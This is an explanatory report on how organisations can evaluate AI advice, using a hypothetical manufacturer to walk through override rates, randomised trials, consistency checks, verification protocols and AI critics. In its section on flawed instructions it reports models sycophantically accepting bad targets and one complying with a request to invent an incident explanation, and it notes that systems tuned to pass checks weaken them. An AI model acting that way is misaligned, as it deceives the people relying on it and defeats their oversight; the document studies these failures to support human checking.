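In one of the four, radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI 440 times and were right 202 times (46%). Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In one of the three successes, specialists judging growths in the bowel overrode the AI 1,205 times and were right 954 times (79%). Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% without the AI and 73% for the AI alone.

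The researchers describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. This doesn't seem to have happened with the knee scans, where the radiologists kept their own answer in 87% of disagreements. They were right in 46% of these overrides, barely better than the 44% expected if they had chosen which disagreements to override at random. The bowel specialists' first answer was right in 58% of disagreements, but they were right in 79% of their overrides, so they could often tell when the AI was wrong.

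#### Correlated errors

People can correct the AI only if they are right on some of the cases it gets wrong. In the table, both are wrong on 8 decisions, so a buyer who resolved every disagreement correctly would reach 92%. Suppose the buyers still score 70% and the AI 82%, but both are wrong on 16 decisions. The correlation between their errors would rise from about 0.15 to 0.60. The buyers would be right on only 2 of the 18 decisions the AI gets wrong, and resolving every disagreement correctly would raise accuracy to only 84%. This could happen if the buyers and the AI both rely on the same misleading price report.

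*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that combine two answers according to how confident each party is. In its model, if the parties' errors are highly correlated, both tend to be unsure when they disagree. Above a certain correlation, no such rule can beat the better party. The paper's short formula for this limit applies only to parties who are barely better than guessing. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a limit of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Tarnbrook should therefore count its disagreements instead of using the formula. The model also leaves out discussions in which the buyer and the AI reach an answer that neither had at first.

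#### Whether synergy is worth its cost

Even when people and AI together decide better than either does alone, the gain may be too small to matter. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the usual measure ignores the size of the gain and what it takes to achieve it. If the AI alone made 82% of Tarnbrook's 2,000 yearly purchases well and buyers with the AI made 83% well, the buyers would add 20 good purchases a year. If their review took 800 hours, each additional good purchase would take 40 hours. That could be worthwhile if one of the 20 prevented a production line stoppage, but not if each saved $50.

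Synergy also only means that people and AI do better together than either does alone, so their joint decisions can still be poor. If buyers alone are right 40% of the time and the AI 45%, being right 50% of the time together counts as synergy, even though choosing at random between two options would do as well.

### Results that appear only for the option taken

Decisions to buy or wait are unusually easy to score, because published prices show how both options turned out. Most decisions, like Tarnbrook's choice of supplier, have selective outcomes, meaning that only the result of the chosen option is seen. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the problem as having to evaluate a new system with data from the old one.

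For example, a lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Suppose a loan officer lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 repay (90%). An AI system would also have chosen 600 applicants, but only 450 of them are people the officer chose. Of those 450, 423 repaid. Nobody knows whether the AI's other 150 choices would have repaid, because the officer turned them down. The AI's repayment rate could have been anywhere from 70.5%, if none of them had repaid, to 95.5%, if all of them had, so the lender can't tell whether the AI is better or worse than the officer.

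The comparison between the officer and the AI depends entirely on the applicants they disagreed about. Both chose the 450 loans with the 94% repayment rate, so comparing that rate with the officer's 90% would be a mistake.

### Random assignment

The most reliable remedy is to decide some cases at random. The lender could pick 50 of the 150 disputed applicants at random and lend to them. If 42 repaid, the repayment rate would be 84%, compared with 78% for the 150 people the officer accepted and the AI would have refused. But with only 50 loans, the 95% confidence interval around 84% is about 10 percentage points either way, so the lender would need to make more of these loans to tell the two rates apart.

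It can also leave every decision to the officer and randomise only who sees the AI's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show why this works even though some outcomes remain hidden. Suppose the lender divides 2,000 applicants at random:

| | 1,000 applicants without AI advice | 1,000 applicants with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 600 | 620 |
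| Repaid | 540 | 570 |
| Not repaid | 60 | 50 |

Because the groups were random, each should contain about the same number of people who would repay. With advice, the officer lent to 30 more of these people, and so refused about 30 fewer. The officer also made 10 fewer bad loans, so the advice prevented about 40 mistakes. The lender can calculate this difference without knowing how many good applicants the officer refused in either group.

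Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can sign a promise to return. A scoring formula based on age and criminal history recommends one or the other. Chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The researchers recorded each person's missed court dates, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity.

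Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases. But it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the share of wrong decisions stayed about the same. A company that tracked only how often staff accepted the advice might have called the system a success.

The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, but the researchers could calculate a range for how well it would have done, as with the lender's 70.5% to 95.5%. The range is narrower when the person and the AI agree more often. Even so, the formula clearly recommended cash bail too often for people who would have stayed out of trouble. It also made significantly more errors than the judge about violent crime. A language model tested on the same cases also did worse than the judge.

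These are interim results from one county, and the advice came from a simple formula, so they provide little evidence of how much a modern AI system would help. The study also judges each decision by how the person would have behaved if released without bail, and ignores whether bail would have changed that behaviour. Its strength is measuring what happened to people after real decisions, whereas many experiments in this field use practice cases.

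### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Sometimes an organisation has already randomised who makes its decisions, without intending to. If a court assigns cases to whichever judge is on duty, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used differences in judges' strictness to compare an algorithm with judges deciding on bail. They concluded that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were useful information.

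The lender could do the same with two loan officers who each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The lenient officer lends to 800, and 680 repay (85%). The strict officer lends to 600, and 534 repay (89%). The AI then picks out the 200 riskiest of the lenient officer's 800 loans, and the lender removes them from the count. The lender knows whether each of the remaining 600 was repaid. If 552 were (92%), the lenient officer and the AI together chose better than the strict officer with the same number of loans. The numbers must match because any lender can raise its repayment rate by refusing more people.

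This method depends on two assumptions. The officers must see similar applicants, which they won't if the difficult cases go to the more experienced one. They must also be equally good at judging risk, because otherwise the lender could credit the AI with the lenient officer's skill. The method can test only whether the AI should refuse more people, because nobody learns what would have happened to applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

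Tarnbrook has only two buyers, so comparing one who often tries new suppliers with one who rarely does couldn't separate the effect of caution from the effects of their other differences. The method suits a bank with 80 loan officers much better.

### Reweighting past decisions

An organisation with no randomisation at all can try to correct its old data. Suppose Tarnbrook looks back at 200 orders for which the buyer's first choice differed from the AI's:

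| | Buyer followed the AI | Buyer overrode the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent orders | 12 of 20 succeeded (60%) | 52 of 80 succeeded (65%) |
| Routine orders | 72 of 80 succeeded (90%) | 18 of 20 succeeded (90%) |
| All orders, as recorded | 84% | 70% |
| All orders, reweighted | 75% | 77.5% |

In the recorded totals, following the AI looks 14 points better than overriding it. But buyers mostly followed it on routine orders, which usually succeed anyway. Reweighting corrects for this by counting each order as 1 divided by the probability of the choice the buyer made. Buyers followed the AI on 20% of urgent orders and 80% of routine ones, so each urgent order where they followed it counts as 5 orders and each routine one as 1.25. The success rate for following the AI becomes (12 × 5 + 72 × 1.25) ÷ 200, or 75%. The same calculation for overrides gives 77.5%, so the advantage disappears.

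The correction works only if Tarnbrook has recorded everything that affected both the buyer's choice and the result. If a buyer rejects a supplier after hearing that its best welder has left, and nobody writes this down, the weights can't account for it. Shroff, Feller and Goel warn that when this assumption fails, the predicted effect of following an algorithm can differ from the actual effect. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this error.

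Reweighting also requires that each choice had some chance of happening in every type of case. If buyers never follow the AI on safety parts, reweighting cannot show how its choices for those parts would have turned out. An order that had only a 1% chance of going the way it did counts as 100 orders, so a single late delivery can change the result. Tarnbrook could use reweighting to look for problems in its old records, but should confirm anything important with a trial.

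### A trial for Tarnbrook

Suppose Tarnbrook's buyers and its AI choose differently on 200 of the 2,000 purchases each year. The buyer records a choice before seeing the AI's. If the two differ, the software picks one at random to order. The quality manager defines success in advance as on-time delivery within budget, without stopping the production line. Whoever judges the result doesn't know whose choice it was.

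After a year, the buyers' choices have succeeded in 70 of 100 cases and the AI's in 80 of 100. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.061.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, from −2 to 22. The AI is probably better in these disagreements, but the buyers could still be slightly ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, Tarnbrook needs

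(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

cases in each group. At 200 disagreements a year, that would take almost three years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

Tarnbrook could shorten the trial by running it jointly with other customers of the same software. It could also measure cost and days of delay, because counting only successes doesn't distinguish an order that is one day late from one that is a month late. And it may not need the usual standard of proof. If Tarnbrook had no reason to favour either side beforehand, the first year's result would make it about 95% likely that the AI's choices are better in disagreements. That may be enough for a reversible change, such as making the AI's choice the default for routine orders. The quality manager should fix the length of the trial in advance, because if it stops as soon as one side is ahead,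 that lead will often be due to luck.

Testing only the disagreements saves a lot of time, because when the buyer and the AI choose the same order, it makes no difference whose choice Tarnbrook follows. A 10-point advantage on 200 disagreements is a 1-point advantage across all 2,000 purchases, or 20 more successes a year. To detect that 1-point advantage by randomising every purchase, Tarnbrook would need about 25,000 purchases in each group.

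The trial can also cover the third arrangement, buyers with AI. Before the draw, the buyer reads the AI's recommendation and records a final choice between the two orders. The draw will match that choice about half the time, and those orders show how well buyers do with advice. If they succeed 76% of the time, the advice helps the buyers, but they would do better to follow it every time. (How far each buyer follows good and bad advice is a separate measurement.)

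A buyer who expects a lottery may stop trying, so the quality manager can compare the time that buyers spend on a choice before and during the trial. She should also let them exclude an order from the lottery if they see a serious danger, such as a supplier about to go bankrupt, as long as they do so before knowing the result. The trial's results won't cover the excluded orders, so she should report how many there were.

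### When people change during a trial

A buyer who has used the AI for a year may work differently from one who started yesterday. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They separate four effects, all measured at the same date. Suppose that, after a year, buyers who have never used the AI succeed 70% of the time:

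| Buyers' experience with the AI | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use it today for the first time | 76% | Immediate effect: +6 |
| Have used it all year | 72% | Habituation effect: −4 (72% against 76%) |
| Have used it all year, compared with never | 72% | Global effect: +2 |
| Used it all year but lose it today | 67% | Skilling effect: −3 |

A short trial would show a gain of 6 points, but the lasting gain is only 2. The buyers may have stopped checking the recommendations. They have also become worse at working without the software, which would matter if it failed for a week.

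A trial that shows advice on randomly chosen cases, as the Wisconsin trial did, can misestimate the AI's effect when people adapt to it. A buyer who sees advice on Monday may choose differently without it on Tuesday, so the cases without advice no longer show how buyers would work if they had never had the AI. Wang and Baiocchi show this bias for three patterns: people increasingly trust the system, grow tired of its alerts, or gradually learn when it is right. The Wisconsin researchers tried to limit the problem by using only first arrests. An earlier test found no sign that advice in one case affected the next, but it may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

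Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising people instead, so that some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different dates. Tarnbrook has only two buyers, so it can't do this. It can at least compare the first three months of its trial with the last three, and have the buyers work without the AI on a few orders each month to see whether their skills are slipping.

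### Two objections to random assignment

Tarnbrook draws lots only when its buyer and its AI disagree, and it doesn't yet know which is better. Many people feel that it is wrong to settle an important decision by lot, but the objection is weak for a purchase of sheet steel. Giving every disagreement to the buyer would also be an untested policy, and Tarnbrook would learn less from it.

The objection is much stronger when a decision affects someone's freedom or health. Few people would accept a court that jailed defendants by lot. The Wisconsin trial avoided this by randomising which cases came with advice, while the judge made every decision. This only partly solves the problem, because some defendants still go before a judge who has less information. Such a trial is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the information helps, and the organisers should stop it once the evidence is clear.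 The lender could leave people in debt if it offered loans by lot to those who probably can't repay, so it should restrict the draw to borderline applicants.

Another objection is that strategic decisions are too few to randomise. This is true of the second plant, because Tarnbrook will build one plant or none. Even if the AI's supplier had 60 customers considering new plants and gave the AI's advice to a random half of them, the results would take six years to arrive and would apply to a model that nobody used any more.

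Tarnbrook can still run an experiment on how people prepare such a decision. It could give 20 teams of managers, perhaps from a business school, the same file on an old plant decision at another company, and let ten of the teams use the AI. Experts who don't know which teams used it would grade the proposals, considering only the information available at the time of the original decision. With ten teams in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. It could show that the AI leads most teams to overlook leasing, for example, but not whether Tarnbrook should build.

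## Testing advice that has no outcome yet

Tarnbrook can't score the AI's main forecast for the plant until 2032, but it can find out in an afternoon whether the AI's answers contradict each other. Suppose the AI gives these probabilities in three separate conversations:

- Demand for refrigerators is high in 2032: 0.6
- The main rival leaves the market, if demand is high: 0.5
- Demand is high and the rival leaves: 0.4

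At least one of these three answers is wrong, because the chance of both events must equal the chance of high demand multiplied by the chance that the rival leaves if demand is high, which is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The board can spot this inconsistency without knowing anything about the refrigerator market.

This consistency check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The 0.4 may be too high, or the rival's chance of leaving may really be 0.67. The inconsistency doesn't affect the decision if the plant is worth building whenever the chance of both events is at least 20%, because 0.3 and 0.4 both favour building. If the plant needs a 35% chance, the advice depends on which figure the AI used, and the board shouldn't rely on it until someone has found out which one that was.

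Asking the three questions in separate conversations matters because an AI that saw them together could multiply its first two answers to get the third, and the board would then be testing only its arithmetic.

### Where consistency checks come from

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test AI systems whose decisions people can't judge directly. The tester asks the system questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for answers that break the relation. For example, a team's chance of surviving the group stage of the World Cup can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but a system can pass any number of these checks and still make errors.

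Fluri and colleagues' main test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. They tried this on 200,000 such positions, which Leela rated from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them, or about 180 positions. In another test, Leela recommended a move that cut its own estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to 0%. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. So a very capable system can still make occasional large errors that a novice could spot. Searching deliberately for failures found up to nine times as many as testing positions at random, which suggests that Tarnbrook should aim some of its questions at the parts of the advice it trusts least.

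Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed the method for forecasts. They used ten rules, including the one about high demand and the rival. They measure an inconsistency by the profit that someone could make by betting against it. With Tarnbrook's numbers, a gambler could stake $0.30 on high demand at the AI's odds and collect $0.50 if it happened. Staking that $0.50 on the rival leaving would then return $1. The gambler has paid $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if both events happen, and the AI values that bet at $0.40. Selling it to the AI at that price brings in 10 cents whatever happens. (The paper uses a more complicated betting rule, but the idea is the same.)

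Paleka and colleagues counted forecasts as failing if they were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the test of opposites on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions based on news articles. Newer models probably do better, but Tarnbrook can easily measure the failure rate of the system it uses.

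More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Across the models and prompts tested, the correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the rule about high demand and the rival, it was between 0.69 and 0.92. The test of opposites was much less reliable, with a correlation of at least 0.60 on one set of questions and a negative correlation on the other. Part of the relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so these results don't justify concluding that a particular forecast is accurate because it passed.

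### Why coherent advice can still be wrong

Suppose the AI gives the plant an 80% chance of running at 80% of capacity or more if the largest customer renews its contract, and a 40% chance if the customer leaves. It also gives the customer a 75% chance of renewing. The overall chance should then be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, which matches the AI's forecast. But if the customer has been talking to a competitor and is only 30% likely to renew, the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The forecast is then 18 points too high, even though the AI's answers are consistent with each other.

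Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the ten rules. If Tarnbrook's supplier tunes its system to pass consistency checks, passing them will be weaker evidence of accuracy.

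### Changing the question

Another way to test advice is to change the question and see whether the answer changes when it should. Tarnbrook could try these versions of its question about the plant:

| Change | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed wording | Ask for the chance that the plant runs below 80% of capacity, instead of at 80% or more. | The two chances add up to 100%. |
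| Irrelevant detail | Add that the proposed site used to belong to a brewery. | The advice stays the same. |
| Stated preference | Add that the operations director favours leasing. | The advice changes little, if at all. |
| Impossible instruction | Ask for a plan that moves half of current production to the new plant and keeps the old plant's output unchanged, with no growth in orders. | The AI objects. |
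| Relevant fact | Cut the expected growth in orders from 6% a year to 2%. | Building looks less attractive. |

The last row is needed because an AI system that always recommended building would pass the first three tests. Fluri and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they asked GPT-3.5-turbo about bail. The model was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

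Tarnbrook should ask each version of the question several times, as in the test that reversed the list of steel suppliers. Suppose the AI recommends building in 16 of 20 conversations with the neutral question, but in only 7 of 20 when the question mentions that the operations director favours leasing. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The director knows the business, so even an unexplained preference is some evidence for leasing, but surely not enough to justify such a large change. The board should then check the decision record for the exact wording of the original question. If it hinted at the answer somebody wanted, Tarnbrook should ask again without the hint.

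#### How AI systems respond to flawed instructions

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. It probably comes partly from training, because people who rate AI answers tend to prefer those that confirm what they already believe.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, put flawed instructions into three invented business cases and gave them to four AI models:

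| Flaw in the instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It defines "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| It wants half of the customers who buy bottles to switch to tubes, with no fall in bottle sales. | Weak challenge | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
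| It asks for an invented explanation of an incident, to meet a customer's deadline. | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The models accepted the flaw in 5 of 12 responses. In the "weak challenge", GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but still tried to comply. Twelve responses are far too few to rank the models, and newer versions have replaced some of the models tested. The test also included no sound instructions, so a model that objected to everything would have got a perfect score. Still, three of the four models accepted the unambitious target, and a manager is much more likely to set a badly chosen target than to ask for a fabricated report.

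The same study tested the models on vague questions, using 30 business scenarios that each contained three of four types of ambiguity, such as an undefined target or two conflicting goals. The models had to identify the three types present. Gemini got 95.6% right and DeepSeek got 83.3%. These scores are less impressive given that choosing three of the four types at random would get 75% right on average.

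Ozturk Birim and colleagues then had management experts resolve the ambiguities, and compared Gemini's advice on the vague and clarified versions. The score for respecting the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the score for how easily a manager could act on the advice didn't change significantly. A detailed, practical plan therefore doesn't show that the AI understood what the company wanted. Nobody knows how any of the advice would have turned out, and the scores came from another AI model. That model ranked answers in a similar order to a panel of 16 managers (a correlation of 0.72), but scored them about a point lower on average.

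Tarnbrook can use this finding by asking the AI what is unclear in the question and settling those points itself before asking for a recommendation. For example, "How should we meet demand until 2032?" leaves open whether the company must fill every order or could turn down the least profitable ones.

### Checking one part at a time

Consistency checks compare the AI's answers with each other. Tarnbrook can also use local checks, which compare the answers with something outside the AI and are each small enough for a person to do reliably. For example, a director who can't assess a demand model can still check that the price of steel in the analysis matches the builder's quote.

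Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of such checks justifies accepting a claim. They adapt interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier", who chooses what to check. Their example is an organiser who wants to know whether an AI-written conference schedule has any conflicts. For Tarnbrook's plant, the method would look like this:

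1. Tarnbrook fixes the claim, such as "all 200 items in the cost file match their sources and add up correctly". If the AI changes the file, the review starts again.
2. A reviewer lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true, before questioning the AI, so that its answers can't influence what is on the list.
3. The reviewer draws an item at random, asks the AI for the supporting record, and compares it with the original.
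4. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. If it passes, the reviewer draws again from the full list.
5. The reviewer accepts the claim once enough checks have passed to reach a threshold set in advance. If time runs out first, the claim remains unaccepted, which doesn't mean it is false.

The number of checks a claim must pass depends on b, the highest possible chance that a false claim passes a single check. After n passed checks, the evidence is worth (1/b)ⁿ. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the evidence has to reach 20. A false claim has at most a bⁿ chance of passing n checks, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. A persuasive answer from the AI doesn't add to the evidence, because only passed checks count.

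#### Allowing for human mistakes

People make mistakes even on simple checks. If a reviewer does a check correctly with probability c, and a false claim would pass a correct check with probability q, then a false claim passes the review with probability b = 1 − c(1 − q). This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim always passes when the reviewer makes a mistake.

In one of the paper's examples, a schedule has 100 requirements, only one of which may fail, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. If the fault exists, a random check would expose it with probability 0.9 × 0.01, so b is 0.991 and the reviewer needs 332 passed checks. This exceeds the number of requirements because each check is drawn from the full list and often repeats an earlier one. A perfectly reliable reviewer could determine whether the fault exists by checking all 100 requirements once.

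Mistakes can also lead the reviewer to reject a true claim, and this risk rises with every extra check. If a is the chance that the AI supplies an adequate record, a true claim will pass n checks with a probability of at least (a × c)ⁿ. For 332 checks at 90% reliability, this minimum is practically zero. Even if the AI always supplied the right record and the reviewer was right 99.9% of the time, the review would need 299 checks, and the minimum would be only 74%. The actual chance could be higher, since not every mistake makes a check fail. Tarnbrook could have a second person confirm each failure before rejecting the claim, as long as it includes that person's mistakes in the calculation.

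A reviewer needs far fewer checks if each one is more likely to expose a fault. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two large tables of numbers, where a quick random test exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Under their assumptions about human reliability, five of these tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for one full recalculation. But the full recalculation would also meet their 5% target if it were somewhat less demanding than they assume.

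Nobody has yet shown that people can carry out such reviews reliably. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the verifier instead of a person, and it didn't follow the prescribed checks or the threshold. When Claude Haiku 4.5 verified Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to difficult science questions, the answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 94% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. On a harder exam, the same verifier accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers but only 25% of the right ones.

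Tarnbrook can estimate its reviewers' reliability by planting errors and measuring how many they catch. But an average catch rate isn't enough for the guarantee, which has to hold for the hardest checks as well as the easy ones.

### Widespread faults and single fatal assumptions

Random checks are good at finding common faults. If 5% of the items on a long list are wrong, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance that all 59 miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. At 20 minutes each, those checks would take about 20 hours. For the same chance, a reviewer who notices only 90% of the faults they look at would need 66 checks, and one who notices 44%, like Tarnbrook's buyers in the planted-error test, would need 135.

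Random checks are bad at finding a fault that occurs only once. If one item out of 200 is wrong, a reviewer who never checks the same item twice needs 190 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. The 59 checks that work well for common faults would find it less than 30% of the time. A reviewer who notices 90% of faults would have only a 90% chance of finding it even after checking all 200 items once.

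This matters for the plant because one wrong assumption could ruin it. The decision may still be right if the cost file has ten small pricing errors, but even a perfect file won't help if the largest customer leaves. Tarnbrook should fully check every assumption that could on its own reverse the recommendation, and check a random sample of the rest. It can find these assumptions by changing one input at a time and rerunning the analysis. If cutting assumed growth from 6% to 3% changes the advice from building to leasing, the growth rate needs a full check.

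Reviewers should also follow up any suspicion raised by their own experience or by another AI system's critique. If a follow-up check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim, just as after a failed random check, although the claim may still be true if the AI cited the wrong record or the reviewer made a mistake. But a follow-up check that passes shouldn't count towards the threshold, because the AI's answers may have steered the reviewer towards the sound parts of the analysis. Zhang and colleagues allow a mixture, in which the reviewer makes a random check with a fixed probability and follows the conversation the rest of the time. If only one check in five is random, the schedule with 100 requirements needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

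### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no single person can identify the right answer, but several people can each rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

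Suppose Tarnbrook's AI also diagnoses 400 faulty refrigerators, choosing one of four causes for each: electrical, mechanical, refrigerant or software. The company has a specialist in each field, but nobody who understands all four. For each refrigerator, it picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the cause lies in that person's field. The specialists say yes in about 100 cases, so Tarnbrook knows the cause in those. In the other 300 or so, they rule out one cause.

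Among those 300, suppose the AI chose the cause that the specialist ruled out in 30 cases. There are three wrong causes for each refrigerator, and the specialist has ruled out one of them at random, so this exposes about a third of the AI's wrong answers. The AI was therefore wrong in about 90 of the 300 cases, and its accuracy is about 70%. In general, with K options and a share q of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out option,

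accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out an option gives less information than knowing the answer. At 70% accuracy with four options, Tarnbrook needs about 3.9 cases with one option ruled out to learn as much as from one confirmed answer. The 300 cases give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and combining them with the 100 confirmed answers reduces it to about 7. Specialists' mistakes also matter more than usual, because a 2-point shift in q shifts the estimated accuracy by 6 points.

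Yin and colleagues report that the method gave accurate estimates on medical and financial benchmarks. It measures performance over many questions that each have one right answer, so it can't score the plant decision, where several options or none could be acceptable. But Tarnbrook can still ask specialists to rule options out. If an engineer says that the ground at the proposed site can't support the building, the board can reject that site without a second opinion on the demand model. If nobody rules the plant out, it may still have a problem that the specialists missed because it spans their fields, such as a construction schedule that the engineer finds reasonable but that finishes after the largest customer's contract expires.

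### Testing the plant advice

Before the board votes, Tarnbrook could run all of these tests in a few weeks. The results might look like this:

| Part of the advice | Test | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for demand, the rival and the largest customer | 30 sets of related questions | 27 sets agree. The other three all involve the rival leaving. | Recalculate the case for the plant with the rival still in the market. |
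| Recommendation to build | 20 conversations for each version of the question | The advice often follows the director's stated preference. | Ask again without any preference, and give the recommendation less weight. |
| 192 routine items, such as prices and past orders | 59 random checks | All pass. | Treat widespread errors in these items as unlikely. |
| 8 assumptions that could each reverse the advice | A full check of every one | Seven have good support. Growth of 6% a year rests on two unusually strong years. | Hire a market specialist, and make the second stage depend on actual orders. |

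These results would give the board good reasons to distrust parts of the advice, but not enough information to decide whether to build. The growth rate is the hardest part to test. A reviewer can confirm that orders grew by 6% in the past, but not how fast they will grow between now and 2032. The tests also depend on what people thought to include. If nobody listed planning permission as a requirement, randomly checking items on the list won't reveal that it is missing.

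None of the tests can show that Tarnbrook asked the right question. The AI could give consistent answers about how to meet demand even if the company would do better to raise its prices and sell fewer refrigerators. Someone outside the project could write a second version of the question before seeing the first, and the board could compare the two.

The tests also can't determine what the owners want. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences and contested judgments from their method because it needs claims that are definitely true or false. A preference about how much debt to accept for how much growth isn't true or false. The owners should write down their limit before they read the advice. If they won't spend more than $25 million, they should reject a $40 million plant even if the analysis behind it passes every test.

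## Using other AI systems as checkers

Tarnbrook's buyers can't properly check every recommendation, but an AI checker, a system that looks for faults in another system's advice, can read them all at little cost. People still have to act on what it reports, and how much work that leaves them depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | A second model reads the recommendation and lists its faults. | Work out which of the faults are real. |
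| Panel | Several models each judge the recommendation, and software counts their votes. | Decide how many votes are enough, and settle the split cases. |
| Grader | A model scores the recommendation against a written rubric, with questions such as "Does it compare at least two suppliers?" | Write the rubric, and check a sample of the scores. |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers. | Read both sides and choose. |

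An AI critic can find a fault that nobody predicted, but its list of faults may be long and partly wrong. Scores from an AI grader are quicker to read, but the grader will probably miss any fault that the rubric leaves out.

### What AI critics catch

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI critics the way Tarnbrook tested its buyers, by planting errors. He put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. His first errors were too easy to find, so he made later ones subtler, often by deleting text. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

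The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Tarnbrook's buyers also did worst on omissions, so a critic may be weakest where the company most needs help. A grader might do better, because its rubric can include a specific check that the recommendation gives the supplier's record of late deliveries, but Litvak didn't test this.

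He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the 10 papers but made 512 comments, and the 11 setups in the test made 3,641 comments in total. Many were probably duplicates, and some may describe real faults in the original papers. Running GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, but someone would have to read about 51 comments on each.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of AI and human criticisms of scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists rated 82% to 86% of each model's criticisms as correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they thought best on each paper and 79% for the one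 they thought worst.

The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important than the human reviewers' correct criticisms. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. The models could make only five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit. The researchers consider this a handicap for the AI, but it may have helped by making the models leave out trivial points.

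About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned, and most of those were correct. But the three models together made only 46% of the criticisms the human reviewers made. The models' common weaknesses included poor knowledge of a specialist field's methods, losing track of details across long files, and exaggerating minor problems. Tarnbrook should expect similar trouble with the customs of the refrigeration trade.

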